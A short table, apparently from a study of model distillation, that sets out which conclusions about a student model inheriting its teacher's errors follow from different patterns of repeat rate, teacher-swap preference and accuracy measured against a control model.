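| Repeat rate, student against control | Teacher swap | Accuracy on teacher's errors, student against control | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Students prefer their own teacher's errors | Lower | The student inherited particular errors, and some replaced right answers |
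| Higher | Students prefer their own teacher's errors | Same | The student inherited particular errors, mostly in place of other wrong answers |
| Higher | No preference | Same or lower | Training had a similar effect with either teacher, or the student inherited errors that both teachers make |
| Same | Students prefer their own teacher's errors | Same or higher | The student inherited some errors, while distillation removed others that it would have shared with the teacher anyway |
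| Same, and high for both models | No preference | Same, and low for both models | The clauses are hard or have a tempting wrong answer; inheritance is not needed to explain the errors |
| Same, and low for both models | No preference | Same, and high for both models | There is no sign of inherited errors on this task |
| Lower | No preference | Higher | The student is closer to the expert standard than the control is |
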